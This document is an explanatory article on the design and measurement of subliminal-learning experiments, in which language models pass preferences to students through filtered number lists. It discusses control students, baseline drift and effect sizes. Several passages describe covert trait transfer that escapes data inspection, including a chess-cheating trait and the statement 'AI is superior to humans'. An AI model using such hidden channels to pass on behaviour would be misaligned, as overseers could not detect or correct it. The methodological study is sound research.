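# Control students and baseline drift in subliminal learning experiments

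## What the number-sequence experiment compares

Subliminal learning is the reported transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training data that never mentions the trait. In the standard example, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trains on those lists. The second model then answers "owl" more often when asked for its favourite animal. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in a 2025 paper, which *Nature* published in 2026. Later papers have rerun the experiment, proposed mechanisms for the effect and looked for its limits. This section takes its account of the original study's design and results from those later papers.

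This matters in practice because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and a trait that passes through lists of numbers would escape anyone who inspects the text for signs of it. The size of the effect is the rate at which the student names the owl minus the rate at which another model does, so it depends on the choice of comparison model.

### From the system prompt to the favourite animal

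The experiment starts with one chat model that has finished its ordinary training, called the base model. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, is the most common choice, and Google's Gemma 3 4B is another. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Experimenters usually make a teacher without changing the base model's weights, by giving it a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before every user message. The prompt in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." It then calls owls the model's favourite animal and asks for answers full of love for them. "A teacher that loves owls" therefore means the base model with this prompt.

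The teacher next gets a request unrelated to owls. A typical one, from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), lists the numbers 378, 232, 489 and 550 and asks for more random three-digit numbers, separated by a comma and a space. The wording and starting numbers vary, and about 640,000 requests are possible. In the rerun by van der Weijden and colleagues, the teacher continues the list with up to ten numbers between 0 and 999. It samples at temperature 1.0, so it draws each token (a word or a fragment of one) according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses requests for exactly ten two-digit numbers and collects 100,000 replies per teacher, ten times the usual amount.

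A filter then throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. In the rerun, each teacher wrote 30,000 replies, and 10,000 of those that passed went into the training set, so that every student trained on the same amount of data. The filter keeps words like "owl" and "bird" out of the training data but cannot remove a slight bias in which numbers the teacher picks, so any signal has to be in that bias. It can be very hard to detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. Both sets had the same peaks at numbers like 123 and 678. They tested one animal with one crude classifier, so a subtler test might do better.

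The student starts as a fresh copy of the base model and goes through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small new dataset. The training program presents a number request and adjusts the weights so that the teacher's reply becomes more probable. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, write the quantity that the program minimises as

L(θ) = −E[log p(z | x)],

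where x is the request, z is the teacher's reply, θ stands for the weights under adjustment, and the average E runs over the whole dataset. The owl prompt is not part of x. Nothing in the formula refers to animals at all.

Most of these experiments do not adjust every weight. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrices and trains small add-ons. A frozen matrix W₀ becomes

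W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, and α is a scaling factor that the experimenter sets. The number r is the LoRA rank. For a square matrix with 4,000 rows, full fine-tuning would adjust 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 add-on has 64,000. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open models, according to Nief and colleagues, and most reruns kept it, although the strength of the effect turns out to depend on the rank.

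Finally, the experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?", and sample 100 answers to each. The student's pick rate for owls is the share of these 5,000 answers that name the owl.

Two steps in this pipeline are random, and each is controlled by a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Reusing a seed reproduces the same random choices. The dataset seed determines which lists the teacher writes. The training seed determines the initial values of the LoRA matrices and the order in which the student sees the examples. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per animal with five training seeds, all on one set of lists. Nief and colleagues drew new lists for each of six runs and found that this draw mattered much more than the training seed. Error bars from five students that share one dataset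 therefore leave out the larger source of random variation.

### Base model, control student, trait student

Suppose the owl appears in 5% of the base model's answers and 12% of the answers from the owl teacher's student. The seven-point difference can't be attributed to the teacher's owl prompt alone, because the student also went through fine-tuning on numbers, which the base model did not.

A control student separates the effect of the owl prompt from the effect of the number task. It is another copy of the base model, which the experimenters fine-tune in the same way on numbers the teacher model generated without a trait prompt. If the control student names the owl in 11% of its answers, six points of the seven-point increase came from the number task, and only one can be attributed to the owl prompt. The six points are baseline drift, a change in stated preferences that comes from fine-tuning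 on the number task itself, whatever the teacher's trait.

| Model | Further training | Answers naming the owl (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 5% |
| Control student | Numbers from the unmodified teacher | 11% |
| Trait student | Numbers from the owl teacher | 12% |
| Students of other animals | Numbers from teachers that love wolves, pandas or cats | 12% |

A control student can drift even though it trains on text it could have written itself, since its teacher is the unmodified base model. With unlimited, unfiltered samples at temperature 1.0, the weight updates would cancel out, because the average of the gradient of log p(z | x) is exactly zero when z comes from p itself. But the dataset holds only 10,000 replies, the student goes through them several times, and the filter has already removed some of what the model would naturally write. Each of these can leave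 a net change in the weights. Since the LoRA add-ons act on every input, a change learned from numbers also applies when the student answers questions about animals.

Control students sometimes show almost no drift from the base model, and sometimes they drift downwards. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes three researchers from the original study, tested the transfer of traits other than animal preferences. When the trait was skill at counting letters, the control student scored 26.6% and the base model 27.3%. When the trait was cheating at a computer chess game, the base model cheated in 10.9% of games, and students of teachers without the trait cheated in at most 7.3%. The trait student cheated in 58.3%, so comparing it with the base model instead of the controls would slightly understate the transfer. The choice of baseline hardly matters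 for an effect that large, but when the preference for an animal moves by only three or four points, it can determine whether there is an effect to report.

A control student is more useful the more closely it matches the trait student. In the letter-counting experiment, the two were closely matched because they trained on the same 11,000 prompts with the same settings and seed, and their datasets differed only in which model had written the answers. The length of training has to match too. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that training the small model Pythia-160M for longer could strengthen the transfer but also damaged the student's general command of language. Control students suffered similar damage, which a control stopped early would not show.

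When the teacher gets its trait by some method other than a system prompt, the control must use the same method. In some of their experiments, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a favourite animal by fine-tuning them on invented documents about it. The control used a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on documents that mention no animals. Otherwise the comparison would have mixed the effect of the trait with the side effects of fine-tuning the teacher.

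### Students of other animals

A system prompt about owls also brings in animals, favourites and strong feeling, which the unmodified teacher's prompt does not contain. Any of these could make a trait student score higher than its control. The fourth comparison therefore uses students of teachers that love other animals, whose prompts follow the same template with "wolf" or "panda" in place of "owl". In the invented table, those students also name the owl in 12% of their answers, so the last remaining percentage point of difference is not specific to owls either. If they had stayed at 11%, that small difference would have remained.

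*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports an example of what this comparison can detect. A student whose teacher's favourite colour was emerald gained more on "green" than on "emerald". Someone testing for green who compared this student only with a control student would see the rise in "green" as successful transfer.

Amjith and colleagues compared the same 30 students, each with an animal or a colour as its trait, with three reference points. For each student they ranked 30 possible answers by how far the answer's log-probability had risen above the reference, then counted the students for which the teacher's own trait came first. The count was 5 with the base model as the reference, 1 with a control student, and 17 with the other students in the same category. Against the base model, related answers often gained more than the trait did, for example "hawk"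 in the students of eagle teachers. Subtracting a control student removes the drift from the number task, but not the gains that any animal-loving teacher would produce. Using the other students as the reference removes those shared gains.

If the owl student is compared with eagle and hawk students, and their liking for birds of prey has spilled over to owls, the subtraction removes part of a real effect. Comparing against a mix of animals is therefore safer than comparing against a few similar ones.

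Researchers also define transfer differently. Morgulis and Hewitt require the probability of the target answer to rise above both the base model and a control student. Tang and colleagues report the gain over a matched control, while Zhao and Zhong report the gain over the base model. Readers cannot compare figures from these papers without checking which baseline each team subtracted.

### What the original study claimed

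Nief and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues found the transfer reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix) with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues also studied teachers with harmful tendencies. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, though it was strongest with numbers.

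Cloud and colleagues also reported that transfer requires the student and teacher to start from the same model. For example, a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. They supported this with a mathematical argument that training on a teacher's outputs moves a student in the teacher's direction when the two start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues have since reported transfer between models with different starting weights, so it is now disputed whether a shared start is necessary.

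The original work did include students of other animals, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. Van der Weijden and colleagues noticed a pale blue bar for them in the original figure, missing from the legend and close to zero for all but one or two animals. They thought the near-zero values were the likely reason for the omission and did not rerun that condition, so their study compares only the base model, the control student and the trait student. Its ten animals include panda and phoenix but not cat or penguin, so it retests two of the four Qwen successes that Nief and colleagues list.

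Outside researchers are unlikely to retest the GPT results. Van der Weijden and colleagues describe the GPT-4.x fine-tuning used in the original study as no longer available, and they used open models for that reason. OpenAI is in fact closing the service in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and since 2 July 2026 the same has applied to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers lose access on 6 January 2027. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and any fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the family, was due to shut down earlier, on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* list.

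Even with access, outsiders could not have matched the original procedure exactly, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, including whether it uses LoRA. Independent checks therefore rely on open models, where the original effect was inconsistent. A weak result in an open model may be due to that model, so it is little evidence about whether the GPT results were sound.

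## Measuring a favourite animal from one-word answers

Besides the choice of comparison model, the rule for counting answers and the formula for comparing two students can also change the size of the effect.

### Fifty questions, a hundred answers each

None of the 50 wordings in the usual test mentions the target. Van der Weijden and colleagues sample the 100 answers to each at temperature 1, so the share of owl answers estimates the probability of an owl answer. At temperature 0 the model would give the same, most likely answer to a question all 100 times, and a rise in the owl's probability from 5% to 12% would not show if another animal was still more likely. In Zhao and Zhong's colour experiments, blue was the base model's most likely colour on nine questions out of ten, so at temperature 0 hardly any other colour would have appeared.

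The 50 wordings protect against a quirk of any single question, but averaging over them hides how the answers vary between wordings. A pick rate of 2% could mean that "owl" makes up 2% of the answers to every wording, or that one wording always produces "owl" and the other 49 never do.

If a student's true rate is 5%, about 95% of repeated tests with 5,000 answers each would give a rate within 0.6 percentage points of it. That margin only covers drawing new answers from the same student to the same questions. Different question wordings, or a second student trained on the same lists, could give a rate much further from 5%.

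Blank and colleagues instead use 50 free-form questions and count the responses that express the trait. Zhao and Zhong use only ten questions. In some experiments, they also write the start of the student's reply, for example "The word I have in mind is", and score the next word. This prevents the student from refusing or changing the subject, but the word it produces may not be the animal it would name as its favourite.

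### What counts as naming the owl

Van der Weijden and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, count an answer if the target appears anywhere in it. Morgulis and Hewitt count it only if the target appears among the first five tokens, a rule they take from Cloud and colleagues. Zhao and Zhong compute the probability that the model gives to the exact reply "owl" instead of sampling answers.

Searching the whole answer catches replies in unexpected forms, such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which Nief and colleagues mention as a reply from cat students. But the same search would count "I don't have a favourite, though many people love cats". Long replies are also more likely to include the target. An answer that lists four animals counts for all four, so the pick rates of different animals can add up to more than 100%.

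Stopping after five tokens excludes most of these accidental mentions, but also some real answers. Common short words are usually one token each, so in "My favorite animal is the owl" the word "owl" is the sixth token and the answer isn't counted. A student that switched from single words to full sentences would therefore score lower for owls even if its preference hadn't changed.

Both rules depend on spelling. Nief and colleagues found that wolf students often name the wolverine and that students of dragonfly teachers often name bees. Neither answer contains the target string, so both count as failures, and Nief and colleagues leave open how to score them. Wolverines are related to weasels, not wolves, so the wolf students' answers might come from the shared opening letters, while bees and dragonflies are linked only by meaning. Anyone who accepts near misses would also have to accept them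 from control students, which may sometimes name wolverines too.

Spelling can also cause false hits. A plain string search finds "eagle" in "beagle" and "dragon" in "dragonfly", and the ten animals that van der Weijden and colleagues tested include both the dragon and the dragonfly. Plurals cause further errors, because a search for "wolf" misses "wolves", and "dragonflies" counts as "dragon" but not as "dragonfly". Matching whole words and listing the plurals would fix this. The overlap matters most when experimenters use students of other animals as the comparison, because a dragonfly student that had learned its trait perfectly would also score as preferring dragons.

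Reading the probability directly removes sampling noise and can detect a change too small to show in 5,000 answers, but it depends even more on the exact string. Zhao and Zhong score colours and animals in lower case and do not add in other capitalisations or phrasings. On their ten colour questions, the base model gives "blue" an average probability of only 0.02%, even though "blue" takes 88% of the probability it gives to the 30 colours on their list. Presumably most of the missing probability goes to "Blue" and to whole sentences. As Zhao and Zhong acknowledge, neither figure measures how often the model names blue when it answers freely.

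This means a score can also change without any change in the student's preference. If fine-tuning on numbers made a student slightly more likely to start its replies in lower case, the scores of all 30 colours would rise. The score also doesn't require the reply to end after the colour, so the probability of "red" includes that of "red and gold".

Counting answers does not work for some traits. Morgulis and Hewitt also gave teachers whole statements as their trait, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". They did not expect students to write such sentences, so they averaged the log-probability over the statement's tokens. This average can make a very unlikely sentence look fairly likely, because the later words of a familiar phrase are easy to predict once the first has appeared. For example, if the first token of a five-token sentence has a probability of one in a million and each of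 the others has a probability of one half, the student would write the sentence about once in 16 million answers, yet its per-token probability is 3.6%. A rise in this figure is evidence that training changed the student, but it doesn't show that a user would ever see the difference.

### From pick rates to effect sizes

The pick rate is p = k/n, where k of the n answers name the target. The simplest effect size is the difference between two pick rates, in percentage points.

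Van der Weijden and colleagues report a log-odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a pick rate of 75% means odds of 3. With p_T for the trait student's pick rate and p_C for the control student's,

log-odds ratio = ln[p_T/(1 − p_T)] − ln[p_C/(1 − p_C)].

The value is zero if the two rates are equal and negative if the trait student names the target less often than the control.

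Zhao and Zhong's log-probability gain compares the probabilities of an answer string a before and after fine-tuning:

gain(a) = average over questions q of ln[(p_after(a | q) + ε)/(p_before(a | q) + ε)].

The constant ε is 10⁻¹², which keeps the ratio finite when a probability is practically zero. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

The log-odds ratio can be very large. For example, van der Weijden and colleagues extended the experiment to teachers with a favourite actor or politician. In Qwen, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The odds are 0.0006/0.9994, or about 0.0006, for the control student and 0.78/0.22, or about 3.55, for the trait student. Dividing the trait student's odds by the control student's gives roughly 5,900, and the natural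 logarithm of that is 8.7. The published value is about 8.6. The difference is probably due to rounding, since a control rate of 0.065% would give 8.6.

A rate of 0.06% is three answers in 5,000. If the control student had named Trump six times instead of three, the log-odds ratio would fall to 8.0, and with two mentions it would be 9.1. With no mentions it would be infinite, unless the experimenters added a small correction. The ratio for a rare target therefore depends on a handful of answers from the control student. A move from three answers to 3,900 is clearly a real change, but the difference between a ratio of 8 and one of 9 means very little.

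The table compares this result with those for two animals from Nief and colleagues, the owl and the wolf, and for two invented targets. The owl and wolf students were trained at LoRA rank 8 and are compared with the base model. The log-odds ratios are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Target | Rate in comparison model | Rate in trait student | Rise in points | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
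| Trump | 0.06% | 78% | 77.9 | 8.7 |
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Rare target (invented) | 0.06% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Common target (invented) | 50% | 78% | 28.0 | 1.3 |

The wolf preference moved further than the owl preference in percentage points, but the owl preference moved more than twice as far in log-odds because it started from 1.3%. The invented targets show this difference more clearly. A target that rises from 0.06% to 1% has a larger log-odds ratio than one that rises from 50% to 78%, although a user would hardly notice the first change and would easily notice the second.

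A target that is already common at baseline has little room to rise. Starting from 50%, a student would have to name the target in all but about one of its 5,000 answers to match Trump's log-odds ratio. Nief and colleagues report that Qwen already strongly prefers the panda under its default system prompt, and that the panda results look strange as a consequence. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a higher starting rate for the dragon than the original study had.

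The starting rate also affects comparisons between kinds of trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that, on the log-odds scale, preferences for politicians seem to pass on more strongly than preferences for animals, but they warn that this scale depends heavily on the starting rate. If control students rarely name the chosen politicians, part of the gap may reflect those low starting rates. A comparison in percentage points alongside the ratios would help to show how much.

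The log-probability gain has a ceiling because no probability can exceed 1. An answer that starts at 50% can gain at most 0.7 nats, while one that starts at 0.06% can gain up to 7.4. The ceiling also depends on how the starting rate is defined. Blue starts at 88% as a share of the total probability of the 30 colours, which limits its gain to about 0.1 nats, but it starts at 0.02% as a raw string, which allows a gain of about 8.5. Zhao and Zhong calculate their gains from raw strings.

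A large gain doesn't always make an answer common, either. The student of Zhao and Zhong's scarlet-loving teacher gained 11.4 nats on "red" and 11.0 on "scarlet", so ranking by gain would suggest that it had picked up the wrong colour. But among the 30 colours, scarlet ended with 90% of the probability and red with 9%, which would count as a successful transfer. In three Qwen experiments, on colours, animals and cities, Zhao and Zhong compared gains with final probabilities across pairs of different traits, after removing the overall effect of each teacher and each answer. The correlations were only 0.26, 0.31 and 0.46.

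Averaging log-probabilities over questions can also make a small change in behaviour look large. If the probability of "owl" rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand on one question out of ten, and nothing changes on the other nine, the gain is 13.8 nats on that question and 1.4 nats on average. That average looks respectable next to many published values, but the student would still say "owl" only once in a thousand answers to that question. A pick rate would show no change, which for most practical purposes is the correct result.

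### When the answers stop being answers

All of these scores rely on the student still answering the question. To check this, Van der Weijden and colleagues used another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as a judge. They chose one from a different model family from the students so that it would not favour replies like its own. The judge sorted each reply into one of four categories: a valid answer that names one preferred entity, a refusal, "other / identity leak", and cases where the judge's own output was unreadable. The "other / identity leak" category holds replies that neither answer nor refuse cleanly, including those in which the student declares its love for the target without following the requested format.

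Most replies were valid for every model. Mistral's Ministral 8B gave about the same proportions of valid and invalid replies whatever its training, and Gemma refused a few of the questions about politicians. Qwen changed most. On the animal questions, about 99% of replies from the base model and the control student were valid, but only about 50% of those from the trait students. The judge put the rest in the mixed category. The control student also trained on numbers, so the number task alone can't have caused the drop. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the trait data changed how Qwen answers as well as which animal it names. The 50% figure covers all the animals together, so the students for some animals may have kept answering normally while those for others gave far fewer valid replies.

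The effect on the pick rate depends on what the invalid replies contain. It is easiest to see if the pick rate is split into two parts:

pick rate = v·s + (1 − v)·m,

where v is the share of valid replies, s is the share of those that name the target, and m is the share of the remaining replies in which the target appears. Take a control student with v = 99%, s = 10% and m = 0. Its pick rate is 9.9%. Now let v fall to 50% in the trait student and leave s at 10%, so that the student's preference, whenever it expresses one properly, is exactly the same as before. If the invalid replies never mention the target, the pick rate halves to 5%. The log-odds ratio is then −0.7, which looks like a student that has turned against its teacher's animal. If half of the invalid replies mention the target, the pick rate climbs to 30%.

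Some of that increase may be real transfer. A student that ignores the question and says it thinks about pandas all the time has plainly picked something up from its teacher, and its reply may be better evidence of transfer than the single word "panda". The judge's mixed category includes such replies along with rambling lists of zoo animals, which are not evidence of transfer, so the proportions alone can't show which kind of reply drove Qwen's animal results. Reporting the pick rate among valid replies next to the overall rate, and counting the announced preferences separately, would resolve most of this ambiguity.

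On the politician questions, Qwen's base model and control student refused about 20–25% of the time. The trait students refused less often and gave valid answers instead. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the training made Qwen less reluctant to discuss politicians in general, in addition to strengthening its liking for one of them.

Suppose a control student refuses a quarter of the time and names a certain politician in 8% of the answers it does give, so its pick rate is 6%. If a trait student stops refusing and divides its answers in the same proportions, the pick rate rises to 8%. That is an increase of a third, with a log-odds ratio of 0.3, even though the student's preference among politicians hasn't changed. Every other politician's rate would rise by the same factor, so an experimenter could detect the problem by checking whether politicians who weren't any student's target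 were also named more often.

This mechanism is far too weak to explain the Trump result. If the refusals disappeared and the answers kept their proportions, a rate of 0.06% would become 0.08%. The new answers might not follow the old proportions, since Qwen may refuse when its answer would be controversial. But even if every refusal became "Trump", that would account for at most about 25 of the 78 points. The other 53 or so would have to come from questions that the control student answered with someone else's name.

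## Students set against a control trained on ordinary numbers

The Trump students come from a larger study in which van der Weijden and colleagues compared every trait student with a control student. Other teams have also trained control students, with different models, traits and lengths of training. They report gains over the control of zero to 88 percentage points.

### Ten animals in Qwen

The core of the rerun covers ten animals in Qwen2.5-7B: the dog, dragon, dragonfly, eagle, elephant, lion, panda, phoenix, tiger and wolf. Each animal has five trait students, which trained with the same settings as the control students. Every student made three passes through the data with 66 lists per weight update, for about 455 updates.

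Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the original finding holds up. Their eagle, panda and phoenix students gained slightly more than those in the original study. Their dragon student started from a higher baseline than the original and gained more percentage points, though its relative increase was not necessarily larger.

An unusual baseline does no harm if the control student shares it. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a LessWrong post, gives a hypothetical example in which any Qwen2.5 model trained on lists of numbers might come to like dragons more, for unknown reasons. Subtracting a control student's rate would remove that drift.

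For the elephant, the dog and the tiger, the log-odds ratio was negative, so students of teachers that loved these animals named them less often than the control students did. At most seven of the ten animals therefore moved in the expected direction. If each animal had an even chance of rising or falling, seven or more would rise about 17% of the time. This count ignores the size of the gains, so it understates the evidence from animals with large ones. Still, three animals in ten moved the wrong way, so van der Weijden and colleagues go too far when they write that students "reliably" adopt the teacher's trait.

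Several things could make the ratio negative. The many invalid replies from Qwen's trait students may have lowered their pick rates. The control students' pick rates for these three animals may have drifted upwards, making a trait student with an unchanged preference look low by comparison. Or the dataset for an animal may have been an unlucky draw, which would affect all five students trained on it alike. None of these three animals is among those for which the original study found transfer in Qwen, at least as Nief and colleagues list them, so the failures don't contradict the original result.

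### Actors, politicians and two more models

To test whether the effect extends beyond animals, van der Weijden and colleagues added actors and politicians. They asked the models for their favourites and counted how often each name came up. They then picked two names that came up often, two from the middle of the range and two that came up rarely, making sure to include people from North America, Europe and Asia.

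Politicians' lead over animals on the log-odds scale was statistically significant, but actors' lead was not. The way the teams chose their targets biases this comparison. According to Tang and colleagues, the original study picked animals that the model already tended to prefer. The actors and politicians were deliberately chosen to include rare names, which favours these two groups on this scale.

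Of the three models, Qwen showed the largest effect and Gemma 3 4B a smaller one, while Ministral 8B showed almost none for any trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues take Ministral's result as a sign that the vulnerability may be avoidable. They suspect the cause is its post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), its chat format or the way fine-tuning proceeds.

The null result may instead be specific to the training recipe. All three models were trained with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and a rate that suits Qwen may not suit Ministral. Morgulis and Hewitt used a rate 4.5 times as high for one of their models as for Qwen.

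There is also evidence that a dataset can carry a trait that the student fails to pick up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that would make the teacher's lists most probable, without changing the model's weights. In theory, no prompt fits the lists better than the one that produced them. In Qwen, the average loss on the lists was 0.52 with the default system prompt and 0.41 with the teacher's own, so the animal prompt left a measurable trace in the numbers. On data from teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the search recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

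The same search also identified the trait in datasets that had not shifted the corresponding student. Hu and colleagues then changed the training by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or by adjusting only the embedding matrix, which converts each token into a vector. Both changes strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had not shown it under the usual procedure. Ministral's lists may therefore carry the teacher's preferences too. A trait student that matches its control is evidence about one combination of data, model and training method, and doesn't establish that the data are free of the trait.

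### Chess moves and shorter numbers

Van der Weijden and colleagues wanted a task closer to real distillation than writing random numbers, which teaches nothing useful, so they also had teachers continue chess games. Each request contained a real opening from a public database of about 3,800, and the teacher added up to ten half-moves (single moves by one player) in standard notation. The control student trained on chess moves from the unmodified teacher.

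The preferences still passed on through chess moves, but significantly more weakly than through numbers. The gap was wide for Qwen and small for Gemma. The filter checked only that the moves were in valid notation, not whether they were legal. In preliminary tests, even an ordinarily prompted model rarely produced a fully legal continuation. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that the illegal moves added noise and weakened the transfer. The illegal moves also make the task less realistic as chess training than it looks.

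The other variation changed only the length of the numbers. In addition to the usual range of 0 to 999, teachers wrote two-digit numbers from 10 to 99 or single digits from 0 to 9. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to weaken the transfer, because they leave the teacher less room to encode a preference. In Qwen, however, the log-odds ratio for every animal except the panda rose as the numbers got shorter.

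They tentatively suggest that shorter numbers use fewer distinct tokens, which concentrates the signal. But if the model reads every digit as a separate token, all three versions draw on the same ten number tokens, and the difference must come from something else, such as the order of the digits. The control student may also have drifted differently on each version, which could produce the difference because a log-odds ratio rises when the control's pick rate falls. Reporting the control's pick rate for each length would show whether this happened.

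### Prompted and steered teachers in four models

Morgulis and Hewitt compared control students and trait students in four chat models: Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini. They tested nine animals (cat, dog, eagle, lion, owl, panda, penguin, tiger and wolf) with four random seeds each. They asked the teachers for exactly 30 three-digit numbers, and the filter kept replies with 10 to 40 numbers. Each student trained on 10,000 of these lists for four passes.

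Morgulis and Hewitt compare how often four models pick each animal: the base model, the control student, a student of a prompted teacher and a student of a steered teacher. They count a preference as transferred only if a student's pick rate rises above those of both the base model and the control. The comparison with the control rules out baseline drift, and the comparison with the base model guards against a control student that has drifted downwards. Suppose the base model names the owl in 5% of its answers, the control student falls to 2% and the owl student stays at 5%. The owl student's rate is higher than the control's, but this doesn't count as transfer because the owl student names the owl no more often than the base model does.

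This case is realistic, since control students do sometimes fall below the base model, as they did in the chess-cheating experiment of Dubiński and colleagues. The double requirement is a cautious rule that suits someone who wants to know whether a finished model will behave differently from the original. But it can miss a real influence of the teacher, because something in the owl data did cancel the downward drift. A researcher studying how the signal travels would want to count that influence.

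By this measure, prompted teachers produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models, Qwen. The effect in Qwen looked weak on average and varied from seed to seed. Morgulis and Hewitt cite an earlier finding by Schrodi and colleagues that Llama 3.2 3B does not respond to prompted teachers, and they know of no successful demonstration in DeepSeek-7B or Phi-3-mini. They caution that they may not have found the right training settings. Including the models tested by van der Weijden and colleagues, prompted teachers have had an effect in two of six open models, Qwen and Gemma.

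A steered teacher gets its trait from a change to its internal state instead of an instruction. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Experimenters can add a fixed list of the same length, a steering vector, to the hidden states while the model writes. With h for the hidden state, v for the vector and α for its strength, the rule is

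h ← h + αv,

and Morgulis and Hewitt applied it at every token and in nearly all layers. To find v for the owl, they started from a vector close to zero and adjusted it in 100 steps so that "owl" became as probable as possible as an answer to the favourite-animal questions. They then set α to the largest value at which the teacher still wrote proper lists of numbers.

In all four models, students of steered teachers named the target animal far more often than control students did, even in the three models where prompted teachers had failed to pass on the preference. Steered teachers also passed on whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans". The average probability of the statement's tokens stayed low but rose clearly in every model, and students of prompted teachers showed no such rise. The three models could evidently learn a preference from numbers, so the failures with prompted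 teachers can't come from a general resistance in the students.

The comparison between steered and prompted teachers is somewhat uneven. Morgulis and Hewitt steered their teachers as strongly as the number task allowed, while the prompted teachers all used one fixed wording with no adjustable strength. Part of the steered teachers' advantage may come from having the trait more strongly.

The steered trait is also narrower than a love of owls. Morgulis and Hewitt trained the vector on the same questions they later put to the student, and at high strength it makes a model repeat the target phrase whatever the prompt. A student could pick up a tendency to write "owl" everywhere and still score well on favourite-animal questions. A control student trained on ordinary numbers would not have this tendency, so comparing the two can't distinguish a preference for owls from a habit of writing the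 word. Questions on other subjects would distinguish them. Tang and colleagues, who used fine-tuned teachers, included unrelated prompts like "Two plus two is" and found that the target animal's probability rose much more on preference prompts.

### A cat rate of 91%

The largest gap between a control student and a trait student appears in a mainly mathematical paper, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026). It uses a function called a kernel to analyse how a weight update on one kind of input changes a model's output on another. To test whether the effect extends to a full-sized language model, the paper runs the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with one animal, the cat.

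The cat-loving teacher wrote 15,000 replies, of which 14,853 passed the filter. The unmodified teacher's replies to the same task gave 14,770 usable lists. Each student trained on up to 10,000 replies from one of these sets, and both used the same rank, learning rate and number of passes. Each model then answered each of ten questions 200 times.

| Model | Answers naming the cat | Out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
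| Base model | 3.1% | 62 |
| Control student | 2.9% | 58 |
| Trait student | 91.1% | 1,822 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the control that fine-tuning itself introduces no bias and that the fine-tuning procedure cannot be the source of the cat preference. The second conclusion follows from the numbers, at least for this run, because the two students went through the same procedure and a difference of 88 points is far too large to come from sampling.

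Li and colleagues counted only cats, so their result doesn't support the broader claim that fine-tuning introduces no bias. A control student whose rate for cats stayed at 3% could have doubled its rate for dragons or stopped choosing elephants, and the table would look the same. Such drift would matter to anyone using the same control student to test a different animal.

Even the starting rate for "cat" depends on how the question is asked. When Li and colleagues tested the prompt before generating any data, the teacher answered "cat" 50 times out of 50 with the prompt and seven times out of 50 (14%) without it. If the model's true rate on those questions had been 3.1%, seven or more "cat" answers would come up in fewer than one in a thousand such checks. The check probably used different questions or a different context from the main test. A control student accounts for such differences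 only if it answers exactly the same questions as the trait student, as it did in the main test.

The 91% is hard to reconcile with the weak effect that Morgulis and Hewitt found for prompted teachers in the same model. The designs differ in several ways, notably in the length of training. The weight update counts in the table are calculated from the dataset size, the number of passes over the data and the batch size.

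| | Van der Weijden and colleagues | Morgulis and Hewitt | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | Qwen, Gemma, Ministral | Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, Phi | Qwen |
| Animals | Ten | Nine | One (cat) |
| Training lists per student | 10,000 | 10,000 | Up to 10,000 |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Weight updates | About 455 | About 670 | About 1,560 |
| Questions × answers per student | 50 × 100 | Not comparable (first five tokens scored) | 10 × 200 |

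Li and colleagues trained for more than three times as many updates as van der Weijden and colleagues, which gives a faint signal more time to build up. The control student trained just as long, so the extra training doesn't undermine the comparison, but the 91% may not hold for shorter runs.

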